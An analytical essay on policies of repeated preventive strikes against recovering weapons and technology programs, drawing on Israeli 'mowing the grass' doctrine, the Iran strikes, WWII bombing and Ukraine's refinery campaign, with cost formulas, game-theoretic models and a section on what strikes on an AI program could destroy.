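# Repeated preventive strikes against technology programs that recover

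## What a policy of repeated preventive strikes is

A policy of repeated preventive strikes is a government's standing plan to attack a rival's dangerous technology program, and to attack again each time the program recovers. The informal name, "mowing the grass", comes from Israeli strategists, who used it for periodic operations against armed groups in Gaza and Lebanon. Since 2025 commentators have applied the name to the strikes on Iran, and some writers on AI have discussed doing the same to AI programs. Governments that adopt the policy expect each strike only to delay the program, so the case for it depends on how long the delays last and on the harm and expense of each strike.

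### Prevention, preemption and threats

A preventive strike is an attack meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, when no attack by the rival is imminent. The political scientist Jack Levy, in *Preventive War*, sums up the reasoning as "better now than later". An attacker strikes preemptively when it expects to be attacked very soon and wants the advantage of moving first. On Levy's account, a preemptor does not want war but sees no way to avoid it, whereas a preventer wants to fight now because a later war would go worse. Many writers call both kinds of strike "preemptive", so readers can tell them apart only by checking how soon the feared attack would come.

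A preventive strike is also smaller than a war meant to end the threat for good. Silverstone (2016), in *Haunted by the Preventive War Paradox*, traces the appeal of preventive war to the hope of damaging a rival so badly that it never again poses a danger. In 1885, for example, General Alfred von Waldersee, later chief of the German General Staff, sought security in a great war that would "lastingly cripple" France or Russia. A government with a repeated-strike policy has given up that hope and settles for a series of limited attacks. As Levy notes, a limited strike can still escalate into war if the target fights back.

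An attacker that follows a policy of repeated preventive strikes relies mainly on the destruction itself. The policy also contains a threat, because the target knows that recovery will bring another strike, but it differs from a threat that nobody carries out. Efraim Inbar and Menachem Bacharach give an example of an unfulfilled threat in *The Perils of Containment/Restraint in Israel's National Security Behavior*, published by the Jerusalem Institute for Strategy and Security (JISS). When Israel withdrew from Lebanon in May 2000, Prime Minister Ehud Barak warned that Lebanon would burn if anyone harmed an Israeli soldier. That October, Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, kidnapped and killed three soldiers, and Israel replied with one pinpoint attack.

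A strike's setback is how long it delays the program in reaching its goal. Recovery is the program's return to its pre-strike level. The strike interval is the time between consecutive strikes. The threshold is the level of capability at which the target becomes too strong to strike or gains a lasting advantage.

Setback and recovery time are easy to confuse, but they can differ. Suppose a strike hits a program that is three years from its goal, and the program needs two years to recover. If it then continues at its old pace, it reaches the goal after five years, a setback of two years. If the attack brings it more money and it finishes the remaining work in two years, it reaches the goal after four years, a setback of one year, even though recovery still took two.

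### The motive

The motive for prevention is a power shift, a change over time in what each side could expect to win by fighting. A power shift alone does not explain an attack, because war destroys things that both sides could have divided between them. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argued that there is nearly always a settlement that rational states would both prefer to fighting, and that only two mechanisms explain why they fail to reach it. Either the states hide or exaggerate their strength and resolve, or one of them cannot credibly commit to keeping the bargain. A rising state has this second problem, called the commitment problem, because it cannot bind itself not to use its future strength. That can lead its rival to prefer war now to a deal.

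Suppose two states dispute something worth 100 this year and 100 next year. The stronger state has an 80 percent chance of winning a war this year, but only a 30 percent chance next year. Each side loses 10 by fighting, and a war this year settles the dispute for both years. If the stronger state fights now, it can expect 80 + 80 − 10 = 150. If it waits, it can get at most 100 this year and 40 next year, because its rival could expect 70 − 10 = 60 from fighting next year and will accept no less. Waiting therefore yields at most 140, so the stronger state attacks this year.

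In theory, the two states could make a better deal. The rival could concede 100 this year and 60 next year. The stronger state would then get 160 and the rival 40, which is more than the 30 the rival could expect from a war today. But next year nothing would stop the rival from insisting on keeping 60 instead of 40. Game Theory 101's *Preventive War* explains that, in general, a declining state may prefer to fight on good terms today, despite the losses from fighting, rather than accept peace on bad terms later.

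A limited strike is another option. If it pushes the rival's odds back to where they were, the stronger state keeps its position for a while without fighting a full war. The political scientist Peter Schram calls limited conflict that slows a rival's rise "hassling". But the strike doesn't solve the commitment problem. When the rival recovers, the attacker faces the same choice again, so a single strike can lead to a policy of repeated strikes.

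Levy expects governments to be most tempted to strike preventively when the coming power shift is large, permanent and fast. A fast shift leaves little time to find allies or reach an accommodation. Even a small shift can provoke an attack if it carries the rival across a threshold. Levy's clearest example is acquiring nuclear weapons. Many governments in this position still hold back, as the United States did while the Soviet Union and later China built nuclear weapons. Levy says that an attacker considering a strike on a program near a threshold must weigh how likely and how harmful a response would be, whether the strike would prevent the jump in power, and how long rebuilding would take. If the target can rebuild within a few years, he warns, the benefit may be too brief to justify the risk. Supporters of repeated strikes accept that the target can rebuild but argue that the attacker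 can strike again.

Germany faced something close to this choice in 1875. It had beaten France four years earlier, and France was recovering faster than Berlin expected. The French had paid off their war indemnity ahead of schedule and were reorganizing their army. Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the General Staff, estimated that the reorganization would quickly add 144,000 soldiers, and he urged a second war before France was ready. Chancellor Otto von Bismarck did not doubt that Germany would win, as Silverstone recounts, but he refused. He thought a war fought only to keep France from regaining its strength might unite Russia, Austria and England against Germany.

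### The Israeli doctrine

The standard account of "mowing the grass" is *Mowing the Grass* (2013), by the Israeli scholars Inbar and Shamir, who studied four operations: Defensive Shield in the West Bank (2002), the Second Lebanon War (2006), and Cast Lead (2008–2009) and Pillar of Defense (2012) in Gaza. They assume that Israel is in a long conflict that nobody can resolve. They argue that force therefore cannot achieve a political settlement and that Israel should use it only to wear the enemy down. In their account, Israel first shows much restraint when attacked, then mounts a large operation to destroy as much of the enemy's capability as it can. It also hopes the operation will deter the enemy temporarily and so bring a period of quiet.

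According to Inbar and Bacharach, Israeli governments showed this restraint because they believed that absorbing attacks for a while would earn them legitimacy, at home and abroad, for the operation that followed.

Inbar and Shamir applied the doctrine to an ongoing conflict in the BESA Center's *Mowing the Grass in Gaza*, which they wrote during the Israeli offensive of summer 2014. Hamas, the Islamist movement that had ruled Gaza since 2007, had fired more than 1,500 missiles at Israel in ten days. They advised against trying to topple Hamas because it had deep roots in Palestinian society and the alternatives were Israeli rule, a more radical group or chaos. They thought a negotiated solution was just as unrealistic. They recommended destroying "capabilities that are hard and expensive to rebuild" and argued that "buying time is a legitimate goal." They added that rebuilding would take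 Hamas longer because it was isolated at the time. Their argument already follows the reasoning of a repeated-strike policy, in which the value of a strike depends on what it destroys and how easily the target can replace it.

Pinfold (2026), in *Israel never stopped mowing the grass*, describes the practice less kindly, as centered on punishment. In his account, Israel used disproportionate force against civilian infrastructure as well as armed groups to make the other side accept a ceasefire and a return to the status quo. The difference matters to anyone borrowing the doctrine, because punishment, if it works, changes what the enemy wants to do, while destruction changes what the enemy is able to do. Israel attempted both at once, so it is hard to tell which was responsible for the quiet years.

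Inbar and Shamir limited their doctrine to non-state groups and held that Iran needs separate treatment. They also warned that the doctrine might become outdated if such groups acquired the capabilities of states. By the time of the Gaza war, Inbar thought this had more or less happened. He and Bacharach described Hamas and Hezbollah as highly motivated armies with more missiles than most of the world's militaries, and said the label "terrorist organizations" understated the threat.

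### The argument after 7 October 2023

On 7 October 2023 Hamas attacked southern Israel, killed some 1,200 people and abducted about 240. Critics took the attack as the end of the doctrine. An article in the Los Angeles Times (2023) called the doctrine a spectacular failure that exposed how little control Israel had, and argued that no military strategy could contain the violence for long while two million Gazans, 80 percent of them poor, had no prospect of anything better. The military analyst T.X. Hammes had already objected on other grounds. In *Rewind and Reconnoiter*, Hammes (2023) recalled warning in a 2014 article that Israel could lose international support and soldiers' lives in the repeated operations.

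Shamir, who had set out the doctrine with Inbar, partly joined its critics two weeks after the attack. In *The End of Mowing the Grass* (2023), he argued that limited rounds were no longer enough in Gaza and that Israel had to bring down the Hamas regime, a goal he and Inbar had judged out of reach in 2014. But he kept much of the underlying view, arguing that Israel still could not defeat all its enemies decisively and should still aim to lengthen the intervals between wars.

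Inbar drew the opposite lesson. In an article on containment for JISS, he conceded that the operations in Gaza had not prevented Hamas from rearming, but he blamed Israel's restraint between operations: "Israel did not 'mow the grass' short enough." He argued that Israel had accepted quiet in return for quiet and let Qatari money reach Hamas, which gave Hamas years to dig tunnels and extend the range of its rockets. In *Time to Revise Israel's Military Doctrine*, also for JISS, he called for a larger army and a return to using force preventively, and faulted Israeli intelligence, which knew of Hamas's attack plan but did not convey it effectively to decision-makers.

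Inbar's defense conflicts with the doctrine he and Shamir had set out, which included restraint. Harder and more frequent operations might have kept Hamas weaker, but Israel did not try them in Gaza before 2023, so the record there cannot confirm this. Strategists can also use the same excuse after any failure by saying that the last strike should have been heavier. His point about intelligence seems to me free of that weakness. An attacker who waits for a program to recover has to notice when it has.

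Analysts disagree about whether Israel then gave up the doctrine. Ben-Shabbat and Fredman, in *The New Defense Strategy*, say that its decision-makers discarded the old approach over the following two years because they had concluded that they could not contain groups such as Hamas. Pinfold argues that they expanded it instead. Israel sent ground forces into Gaza, Lebanon and Syria and spoke of total victory, but it never planned for what would follow, and Hamas cells reappeared when the troops left. In Pinfold's account, the strikes on Iran then applied a practice designed for armed groups to a sovereign state. CSIS's *What Is Israel Trying to Accomplish in Lebanon?*, written during the 2026 war with Iran, still describes Israel as prepared to strike armed groups "again and again". Pinfold's argument is stronger when judged by results, because a change in declared aims matters little if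 the enemy keeps returning and the attacks keep resuming.

Another reason Gaza is an imperfect guide to technology programs is that Hamas grew more dangerous gradually as it gained rockets. Israel lost more by acting late than by acting early, but it could still act. When a technology program is approaching a threshold, a single recovery that the attacker misses or answers too late can end the policy.

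### What a strike on an AI program could destroy

The commitment problem has also entered the discussion of AI. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, takes up Fearon's two mechanisms and argues that both of them, and the commitment problem especially, create a significant risk of war. Whether repeated strikes could hold an AI program back is a separate matter, and it depends first on what the program consists of:

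- **Chips:** a strike can destroy the processors that train and run models, and the owner then has to buy or make new ones.
- **Buildings:** a strike can destroy data centers, which the owner can rebuild or replace with sites elsewhere.
- **Power:** a strike can cut the electricity supply, which idles the chips until someone restores it.
- **Weights:** these are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever keeps a copy anywhere can run the model without training it again.
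- **Methods:** a strike cannot destroy algorithms and techniques that people already know or have published.
- **People:** a strike can kill or scatter researchers, but the survivors keep their knowledge.

Chips, buildings and power together provide compute, the computing capacity used to train and run AI models. A program's capabilities depend on its effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. Strikes mostly reduce compute. If a program loses half its compute but doubles the efficiency of its algorithms, it has as much effective compute as before, even without replacing any chips.

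### The questions for an assessor

Anyone who has to judge a proposal for repeated strikes needs answers to these questions, in this order:

1. How much delay would each strike buy, and how much would the whole series buy?
2. Would the target rebuild, or would it give up?
3. Would limited strikes serve the attacker better than a full war, or than accepting the program?
4. Do the estimates fit what happened to the nuclear programs that states attacked before 2025, and to Iran's in 2025 and 2026?
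5. How fast would an AI program recover?
6. What would trigger the next strike, and could the attacker see it in time?
7. How might the target retaliate, and how far could the fighting spread?
8. What would the policy cost to keep up, and how would it end?

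## Calculating how much delay the strikes buy

An assessor can work out roughly how often an attacker would have to strike, what the strikes would cost, and whether there is a limit to how long they can delay the program. The examples below use an invented program only to illustrate the method.

### When every strike buys the same delay

Suppose a program is four years from its threshold and each strike sets it back two years. A strike today leaves the program six years away. Two years later it is four years away again, so one strike every two years keeps it between four and six years from the threshold. More generally, if each strike sets the program back s years, the attacker needs on average one strike every s years to keep it below the threshold.

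If the attacker strikes less often, the program advances despite the strikes. With a strike every three years, this program gets one year closer to the threshold in each interval and crosses it after 12 years.

In 1943, American bombers did not attack Germany's ball-bearing plants often enough to prevent their recovery. Air University's *Strategic Bombing Surveys*, a reprint of the official American study of the bombing of Germany, describes the attacks on Schweinfurt, whose plants made about half of the country's ball bearings. After the first raid in August, output fell to 35 percent of its earlier level. The Americans lost 62 of 228 bombers in the second raid, in October, and did not return for four months. Germany used the pause to disperse the industry and redesign equipment to need fewer bearings. By autumn 1944, production was back to its old level despite further attacks. The surveyors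 found that the attacks had no measurable effect on essential war production.

### What the series costs

Let c be the cost of one strike, with money, lives and diplomatic damage all put on a single scale. People usually give a cost less weight the further off it is, and a discount factor d expresses this. If d is 0.95, a cost of 100 counts as 95 when it falls a year from now and as about 90 when it falls in two years. If the attacker strikes today and then every s years without end, the total is:

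c + c·d^s + c·d^(2s) + … = c / (1 − d^s)

The formula follows from a shortcut. After the first strike, the attacker faces the same endless series again, only s years later. The total T must therefore equal c + d^s·T, and solving for T gives c / (1 − d^s). With d at 0.95, the totals are:

| Setback from each strike | Strikes in the first ten years | Total discounted cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 months | 20 | about 39c |
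| 1 year | 10 | 20c |
| 2 years | 5 | about 10c |
| 5 years | 2 | about 4c |

Official estimates of the delay from a single real attack cover most of this range. After Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, the Israel Atomic Energy Commission said the strikes had set Iran back "by many years", while the Pentagon estimated one to two years, according to Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program*. Miami Herald's *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say*, a Reuters report from May 2026, gives US intelligence agencies' estimates of the time Iran would need to build a bomb as three to six months before the strikes and about nine months to a year afterward, a gain of roughly six months. If every later strike delayed Iran as long as the first, the policy would cost about 39c using the intelligence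 figure and between 10c and 20c using the Pentagon's.

The total cost also depends on the discount factor, d. If d is 0.98, a strike every two years costs about 25c. The formula also assumes that every strike costs the same, but the risk of starting a larger war grows with each round.

### When the target learns

The target may get better at repairing damage or hiding important parts of the program, so that each strike delays it less than the one before. If the first strike causes a delay of s and each later delay is r times as long as the previous one, with 0 < r < 1, then n strikes cause a total delay of s(1 − r^n)/(1 − r). This total stays below s/(1 − r) no matter how many strikes there are.

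If the first strike sets the program back two years and each later setback is 0.8 times the one before (r = 0.8), the first three strikes delay the program by about 4.9 years (2 + 1.6 + 1.28). The next seven add only 4.0 years, with the tenth adding about three months, and the total delay can't exceed 10 years. Because the strikes have to come closer together, the cost rises much faster than in the table. The limit on total delay also depends heavily on r. It is 20 years if r is 0.9 and four years if r is 0.5.

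This ceiling exists only if setbacks keep shrinking toward nothing. If ordering and installing machinery always takes the target at least six months, setbacks stop shrinking at six months. The attacker can then delay the program indefinitely, though it has to strike twice a year. An assessor should therefore estimate the shortest possible repair time as well as how fast repairs are improving.

Meduza (2026) found that the Russian oil refining capacity knocked out by Ukraine's long-range drone campaign peaked at 1.6 million barrels a day in mid-September 2025. By late October, the amount of capacity offline had returned to normal, although Ukraine was attacking only slightly less often. Refinery operators had apparently learned to bring repaired or spare units into service quickly.

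The delay from an attack can be negative if the attack provokes the target into moving faster than it otherwise would have. *Attacking Iran's Nuclear Program* (Eisenstadt, 2025) judges that Israel's covert campaign had reached diminishing returns by 2021 and may have become counterproductive. In April 2021, an explosion at the Natanz enrichment plant destroyed or damaged thousands of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Iran replaced them with more advanced models and raised its enrichment level to 60 percent. Eisenstadt partly blames the poor results on Israel's reluctance to back sabotage with military force, so open strikes may not have the same results. But a War on the Rocks article on the 2026 campaign reports that two rounds of open strikes had made Iran's enriched uranium harder to find.

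### When the attacker learns, or defenses stay down

Setbacks can also grow with each strike. If the first is two years and each later one is 1.1 times the last, ten strikes delay the program by about 32 years, and the total delay has no upper limit as strikes continue. Later strikes may also cost less. If the first costs c and each later one costs 90 percent of the one before, a strike every two years costs about 5c in all instead of 10c.

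Germany's fighter force is the clearest case of a loss that made later attacks easier. Allied bombers hit every known German aircraft plant in early 1944, yet the German air force accepted 39,807 aircraft that year, up from 15,596 in 1942. But American escort fighters were shooting down hundreds of German planes each month. Germany lost experienced pilots with them, and by spring its fighters could no longer mount an effective defense. The Allies could then attack the oil industry repeatedly, as they had been unable to do with the plants at Schweinfurt.

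As the Allies repeatedly attacked Leuna, the largest German synthetic oil plant, it restarted faster but recovered less of its capacity. They attacked it 22 times from May 1944. Workers needed about ten days to restart it after the first attack but only two or three after the attacks of July 7 and July 20. Successive recoveries peaked at 75, 53, 35, 28 and 15 percent of capacity. The shorter time between attacks explains only part of this decline. About 40 days after the May 28 attack, the plant was running at 75 percent, but 44 days after the October 7 attack, with one small raid in between, it had reached only 28 percent. Leuna averaged 9 percent of capacity from the first attack to the end of the war. Holding it there took 6,552 bomber flights, an effort that few governments would sustain outside a full-scale war.

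Russia's refineries also became harder to keep running. Meduza reports that Ukraine has probably learned to hit equipment that is harder to repair. *Ukraine's refinery strikes settle into a routine of damage, repair and restart* (Aris, 2026) reports that Ukraine had struck all 30 major refineries by July 2026. Its figures for the damage range from a quarter of refining capacity offline to a 45 percent fall in throughput. bne IntelliNews' *Russia's oil sector bruised but not broken by Ukraine's drone strikes* adds that repeated heating, cooling and emergency repair wear a plant down. An analyst who estimated r from the quick repairs of October 2025 would have expected the campaign to fade, but nine months later it was doing more damage than ever. Ukraine may also have been striking harder by then, so these figures don't show how much of the increase came from learning.

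The United States has tried to make later strikes on Iran easier in similar ways. Three US officials told Stewart and Ali (*Exclusive-US strikes on Iran strengthen Trump's options for new escalation, officials say*, 2026) that the July 2026 strikes were partly aimed at capabilities Washington would want to destroy before attempting more complex operations. The Pentagon has also hurried to test bombs that may penetrate deeper than those it dropped in 2025, according to Al-Monitor's *Iran’s Pickaxe mountain tests limits of Trump’s military options* (2026).

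Destroying defenses helps the attacker only until the target replaces them. Eisenstadt reports an Israeli assessment that Iran's air defenses might recover within a year or two of the 2024 strikes. If strikes are further apart than that, the attacker may have to destroy the defenses again each time.

### Which losses the target can rebuild

The delay from a strike depends more on how long the target needs to replace or work around what it lost than on how much the strike destroyed. Suppose a strike destroys three things a program needs, which take one, two and six years to replace. If the target rebuilds all three at the same time, the strike delays the program by at most six years. If the strike misses the six-year item, the delay is at most two years, even if the damage looks much the same.

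Eisenstadt's comparison of Iran with Iraq and Syria fits this rule. Iraq and Syria each initially depended on a single reactor, and replacing it or finding another route to a bomb could take at least five to seven years. Iran spread its centrifuges over several sites. Because a small secret plant might need only a few hundred advanced machines, Eisenstadt thought Iran could regain significant enrichment capability within a year or two of a strike. The formula above gives about 4c for a six-year setback and about 20c for a one-year setback.

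Some losses are hard to replace because the target cannot buy what it needs. After a Ukrainian strike on the Orsk refinery, regional governor Yevgeny Solntsev said that repairs could take up to six months because sanctions blocked the supply of foreign equipment, according to PBS's *Ukrainian drones strike major oil refinery deep inside Russia, setting it ablaze*. Experience is also hard to replace. Speaking of Israel's killing of Iranian nuclear scientists, the former weapons inspector David Albright told Reuters that knowledge can't be bombed "but know-how certainly can be destroyed". Even a permanent loss delays a program only until it finds a way around the loss. Iraq, for example, turned to enriching uranium after Israel destroyed its reactor in 1981.

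The length of the delay also depends on what survives the strikes. As of May 2026, inspectors could not verify the whereabouts of about 440 kilograms of Iranian uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for ten bombs if enriched further. CSIS's *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran’s Nuclear Program* points out that building one weapon from the remnants would take less time than reconstituting the whole program. An attacker that mainly fears a single bomb will therefore overestimate the delay if it counts the time needed to restore every facility. Growth in compute elsewhere could similarly shorten the delay to an AI program.

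### Why the attacker needs a margin

No attacker knows s exactly, so it needs a margin, which is how far the program still is from the threshold when a strike comes. Suppose an attacker strikes every two years because it believes each strike buys two years, but each buys only one. It loses a year of margin in each interval. If the margin is three years at the first strike, the program crosses the threshold six years later, after three strikes that all seemed to succeed.

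The attacker can also lose its margin through bad luck, even if its estimate of the setbacks is right on average. Suppose each setback is equally likely to be one year or three, the attacker cannot tell which, and it strikes every two years. With a starting margin of two years, the program has about a 38 percent chance of crossing the threshold within four strikes and a 55 percent chance within ten. With a margin of four years, the chance over ten strikes falls to 23 percent. An attacker that could measure each setback accurately would do better, because it could strike sooner after a short one.

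Iran's missile arsenal illustrates how large such errors can be. An article in The Jerusalem Post on the 2026 war claimed that the attacks had cut the arsenal from 2,500 ballistic missiles to 1,000 at most and delayed large-scale production by several years. But in November, *Iran ‘building 50 missiles a month’ in push to replenish arsenal* (Cregor, 2026) reported that Iran still had at least 1,700 missiles. At 50 a month, it would need about 16 months to get back to 2,500. Production may have suffered badly, but an attacker that relied on the first count would have expected much more time.

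In the example where each strike sets the program back two years, two more years of margin require one extra strike, because the attacker has to begin two years sooner. The political consequences may be more serious. Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* argues that uncertain intelligence pushes attackers to err on the side of caution, and that enough caution would justify bombing even a peaceful nuclear energy program. Kreps and Fuhrmann (2011), in *Attacking the Atom*, studied 16 attacks on nuclear facilities and found that the ones that delayed a program came well before the threat was imminent, when international law gives an attacker the least support.

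### The four estimates

An assessor has to estimate the setback from the first strike, how much later setbacks will shrink or grow, the cost of each strike, and how far the program now is from the threshold. Each estimate should be a range, since official estimates of the setback from the June 2025 strikes ran from months to many years.

The setback, its trend and the distance determine how late strikes can push the crossing. If the program is four years away, the first setback is two years and r is 0.8, the attacker can postpone the crossing until at most 14 years from now, however much it spends. That may be long enough if the attacker expects a settlement or a change of government within a decade, but not if it needs 20 years. Eisenstadt calls the use of the time gained "the most important question". He notes that in Iraq and Syria the delay lasted long enough for unforeseen wars to keep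 both countries from getting the bomb.

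## Predicting whether the target will rebuild

The delay calculations assumed that a program automatically grows back at some speed after a strike. Keohane and Zeckhauser's *The Ecology of Terror Defense* similarly treats an armed group's capacity as a stock, like pollution, and concludes that a government controls it best by combining periodic cleanup with steady abatement in between. But pollution builds up whether or not anyone plans to remove it, while the leaders of a weapons program may decide not to rebuild if they expect to lose whatever they build. Likewise, the attacker has little reason to strike if it expects the target to start rebuilding the next day.

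### Gibilisco's game

Michael Gibilisco of the California Institute of Technology modeled this puzzle as a game in a 2023 paper called *Mowing the Grass*, the same title as Inbar and Shamir's article. An armed group chooses whether to invest in its capacity for violence, and a government sees that choice before deciding whether to attack. Capacity lasts until the government spends resources to destroy it. The game never ends, so the group always has the chance to rebuild.

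An equilibrium of such a game is a pair of plans in which neither side could do better by changing only its own. When building and attacking are both too burdensome to do in every period, Gibilisco finds three equilibria. In the deterrence equilibrium, the group never builds, because the government would always attack if it did. In the unchecked build-up equilibrium, which Gibilisco calls the "rampant-terrorism" equilibrium, the group always builds and the government never attacks, since the group would only rebuild. In the mowing-the-grass equilibrium, both sides randomize. The group builds in some periods, the government attacks in some, and neither can predict exactly when the other will act.

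For the cycle of strikes and rebuilding to occur, each side only has to be unpredictable to the other. Neither has to choose at random, because cabinet quarrels or budget troubles can make its decisions hard to predict. The cycle can also occur without a desire for revenge or a misjudgment of the other side's strength, two common explanations for recurring fighting.

All three equilibria can exist at the same costs, so an assessor can't predict the outcome from cost estimates alone. The outcome also depends on what each side expects. If the target is convinced that every attempt to rebuild will bring a strike, it doesn't rebuild, and the government never has to strike again. If the target has doubts, the same government with the same military capability may end up in the cycle of strikes and rebuilding. Inbar's complaint that Israel did not mow "short enough" amounts to a claim that Israel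 settled for the cycle when deterrence was available. The game can't show whether he was right, because it doesn't explain how a government moves from one equilibrium to another.

### A version with two levels of capacity

Suppose the target's capacity is either low or high. This simplifies Gibilisco's model, but changes in costs still move the results in the directions Gibilisco reports. In each period, a target at low capacity may build, at a cost of k. The government sees this and may strike, at a cost of c, which returns the target to low capacity before it does any harm. If the government does not strike, the target gains b that period and the government suffers harm h. Both sides discount each further period by δ, written as d in the cost formula above. For a weapons program, h might represent the influence the target gains and the danger it creates in each period at high capacity.

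Take δ = 0.9, h = b = 1 and c = 4. If the government never strikes, the harm goes on forever and costs it 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 in all. A strike that ended the program for good would therefore be a bargain at 4. A strike that bought a single period of quiet would save only 1, and the government would have wasted its money. So the value of a strike depends on the probability, x, that the target builds in any given period. Relief from the strike continues into each later period with probability 1 − x, which makes it worth:

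h + hδ(1 − x) + hδ²(1 − x)² + … = h / (1 − δ(1 − x))

The government is undecided between striking and waiting when this equals c. Solving for x gives:

x = [h/c − (1 − δ)] / δ

With these numbers, the target builds with probability one in six. The formula applies only when the cost of a strike, c, lies between h and h/(1 − δ), here between 1 and 10. If c is below 1, a strike is worthwhile even when the target rebuilds at once, and if c is above 10, a strike is never worthwhile.

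A similar calculation gives the probability, y, that the government strikes a target at high capacity. The target pays k once and then gains b in every period until a strike comes. It is undecided about building when:

k = b(1 − y) / (1 − δ(1 − y)), which gives y = 1 − k/(b + δk)

If k is 2, the government strikes with a probability of 29 percent in each period. After a strike, the target rebuilds in the sixth period on average and keeps its new capacity for another 2.5 periods before the next strike. Strikes are therefore 8.5 periods apart on average, and the target has high capacity for 2.5 of those 8.5 periods, or 29 percent of the time. The table shows how these figures change with the two costs.

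| Building cost (k) | Attack cost (c) | Chance that the target builds | Chance that the government strikes | Periods between strikes | Share of periods at high capacity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 4 | 17% | 29% | 8.5 | 29% |
| 4 | 4 | 17% | 13% | 12.7 | 53% |
| 0.2 | 4 | 17% | 83% | 6.2 | 3% |
| 2 | 6 | 7% | 29% | 16 | 16% |

Doubling the building cost, say through sanctions, nearly doubles the time the target spends at high capacity. This follows from how each side keeps the other uncertain about what it will do. A target will pay twice as much to build only if it expects to keep the result for longer, so the cycle can continue only if the government becomes less likely to strike. The target's chance of building doesn't change, because it depends only on how long a lull the government needs to make a strike worthwhile.

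The same reasoning implies more frequent strikes when the cost of building is very low. At k = 0.2, the target would build all the time unless the government struck almost at once, so the government strikes in 83 percent of the periods in which it sees high capacity. The target then rarely benefits from its capacity, but strikes occur about every 6 periods instead of every 8.5.

The government also does badly in the cycle. Whenever the target is at high capacity, the government expects the same total loss from striking as from never striking again. In the example, it loses 4 from the strike and an expected 6 from further harm and strikes, for a total of 10, the same as if it left the target alone forever. Under deterrence, it would lose 4 once. Peter Schram's models of hassling also include full war in the comparison.

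### The peace-making dilemma

Gibilisco calibrated the game to data on rockets fired from Gaza over time, choosing the players' incentives so that the game reproduces the pattern in the data. In the fitted game, an outsider who wants less violence can do comparatively little in the long run by changing the government's incentives. Changing the group's incentives to build has larger effects, but with each improvement, either the group spends more time at high capacity or the government attacks more often. Gibilisco calls this a peace-making dilemma.

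The rows for k in the table show the same trade-off between high capacity and frequent attacks. The weak effect of the government's incentives seems to come from the Gaza numbers rather than the logic of the game. In the invented example, raising the attack cost from 4 to 6 nearly halves the time at high capacity.

These predictions are about long-run averages and hold only if both sides settle back into the cycle after the change, which may not happen. If the building cost rises from 2 to 4 but the government keeps striking as readily as before, the target would have to spend 4 on capacity that it can expect to be worth only 2 before the next strike, so it would stop building. If strikes become more expensive for the government but the target keeps building as often as before, each strike would cost 6 and bring relief worth 4, so the government would stop striking and the target could build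 freely. In both cases, the first reaction is the opposite of what the table shows. A government that can bind itself to a fixed rate of strikes may therefore gain from sanctions even where the dilemma predicts that it won't.

Severe enough sanctions can also end the cycle. In the example, capacity that the target keeps forever is worth 10, so the target would not build at a cost above 10 even if nobody ever attacked. The dilemma applies to pressure that makes rebuilding more expensive but still worthwhile.

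### Strikes that fail or spread the fighting

In the two-state version, every strike works. If a strike instead destroys the target's capacity only with probability p, the government needs 1/p attempts on average for each success, and the formula for x still holds with c/p in place of c. At p = 0.5, the effective cost of a strike is 8, not far below the limit of 10. Below p = 0.4, the government does better by never striking.

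Failed strikes also weaken deterrence. The formula for y gives the lowest chance of a successful strike in each period that makes building unprofitable. An assessor can compare this threshold with the estimated chance that the attacker notices the rebuilding, decides to act and destroys the new capacity. To deter building, that combined chance has to be at least 29 percent when k is 2, and at least 83 percent when k is 0.2. If rebuilding costs that little and strikes work only half the time, the target builds even under constant attack. The government then has no reason to keep striking, and unchecked build-up is the only equilibrium left.

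The target may also replace what it lost with something different. T.X. Hammes described this pattern to War on the Rocks. When Israel strengthened its surface defenses, Hamas dug tunnels under them. Israel mounted a major operation against the tunnels, and Hamas turned to more rockets. Israel neutralized the rockets with its Iron Dome missile defense, and Hamas spent years preparing an attack that could defeat both Iron Dome and the new border wall. In the game's terms, h may rise from one round to the next, in which case an estimate based on the last round will be too low.

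Gibilisco's game assumes that the government watches the investment before it acts, and this assumption fits some recent strikes. After a wave of American attacks on Iran in 2026, the German broadcaster DW quoted President Trump on the radar equipment that Iran had been rebuilding: "We waited until it was almost built, and then we hit it." But Iran retaliated with rockets and drones against American facilities in the region, and the two-state version of the game leaves out such retaliation.

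The simplest way to include escalation is to add its expected cost to c. If each strike carries a 5 percent chance of a wider war that would cost the government 100, a strike costs 9 instead of 4. In the cycle, the target then builds only once in 81 periods. At 7 percent, the cost passes 10, and the government stops striking altogether. A small error in estimating the risk of war can therefore change the prediction from a program that hardly ever rebuilds to one that rebuilds freely. The long quiet at 5 percent is also fragile because, as explained earlier, the government would not find striking worthwhile under any other pattern. If the target simply kept building, the strikes would soon stop.

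### When a threshold ends the game

A government that lets one build-up pass in Gibilisco's game can always strike the next period. A rival close to a nuclear weapon may not leave it that chance. Suppose that in each period at high capacity without a strike, the target has a probability q of crossing a threshold. From then on the government can never strike, and it suffers a lasting loss, D, worth 100, ten times the cost of enduring the ordinary harm forever. If the government never strikes at all, it can now expect to lose:

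(h + δqD) / (1 − δ(1 − q))

With q at 2 percent, this comes to about 24 instead of 10. The government gains more from each period of relief, so it keeps striking a target that rebuilds quickly. In the cycle, the probability that the target builds is 55 percent instead of 17 percent. The target could cross in any period without a strike, so it eventually will if the cycle continues long enough.

With q at 10 percent, the government loses about 53 if it never strikes and 40 if it strikes in every period forever. It will therefore strike whenever it sees high capacity, even if it expects the target to start again at once. A target that knows this has nothing to gain from building, so deterrence becomes the only equilibrium. This shift occurs at a q of about 5.6 percent. A threshold can thus help the attacker by making its threat to strike every time believable.

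That result assumes that the government sees every build-up and that every strike works. The threshold also gives the target more to gain from building. If crossing it is worth 100 to the target, q is 10 percent and k is 2, the government needs at least an 83 percent chance of a successful strike in each period to make building unprofitable, compared with 29 percent without a threshold. At 80 percent, the target builds despite continual attack. One strike in five fails, and one failure in ten lets the target cross the threshold, so its chance of crossing is 2 percent per period and about even within 34 periods.

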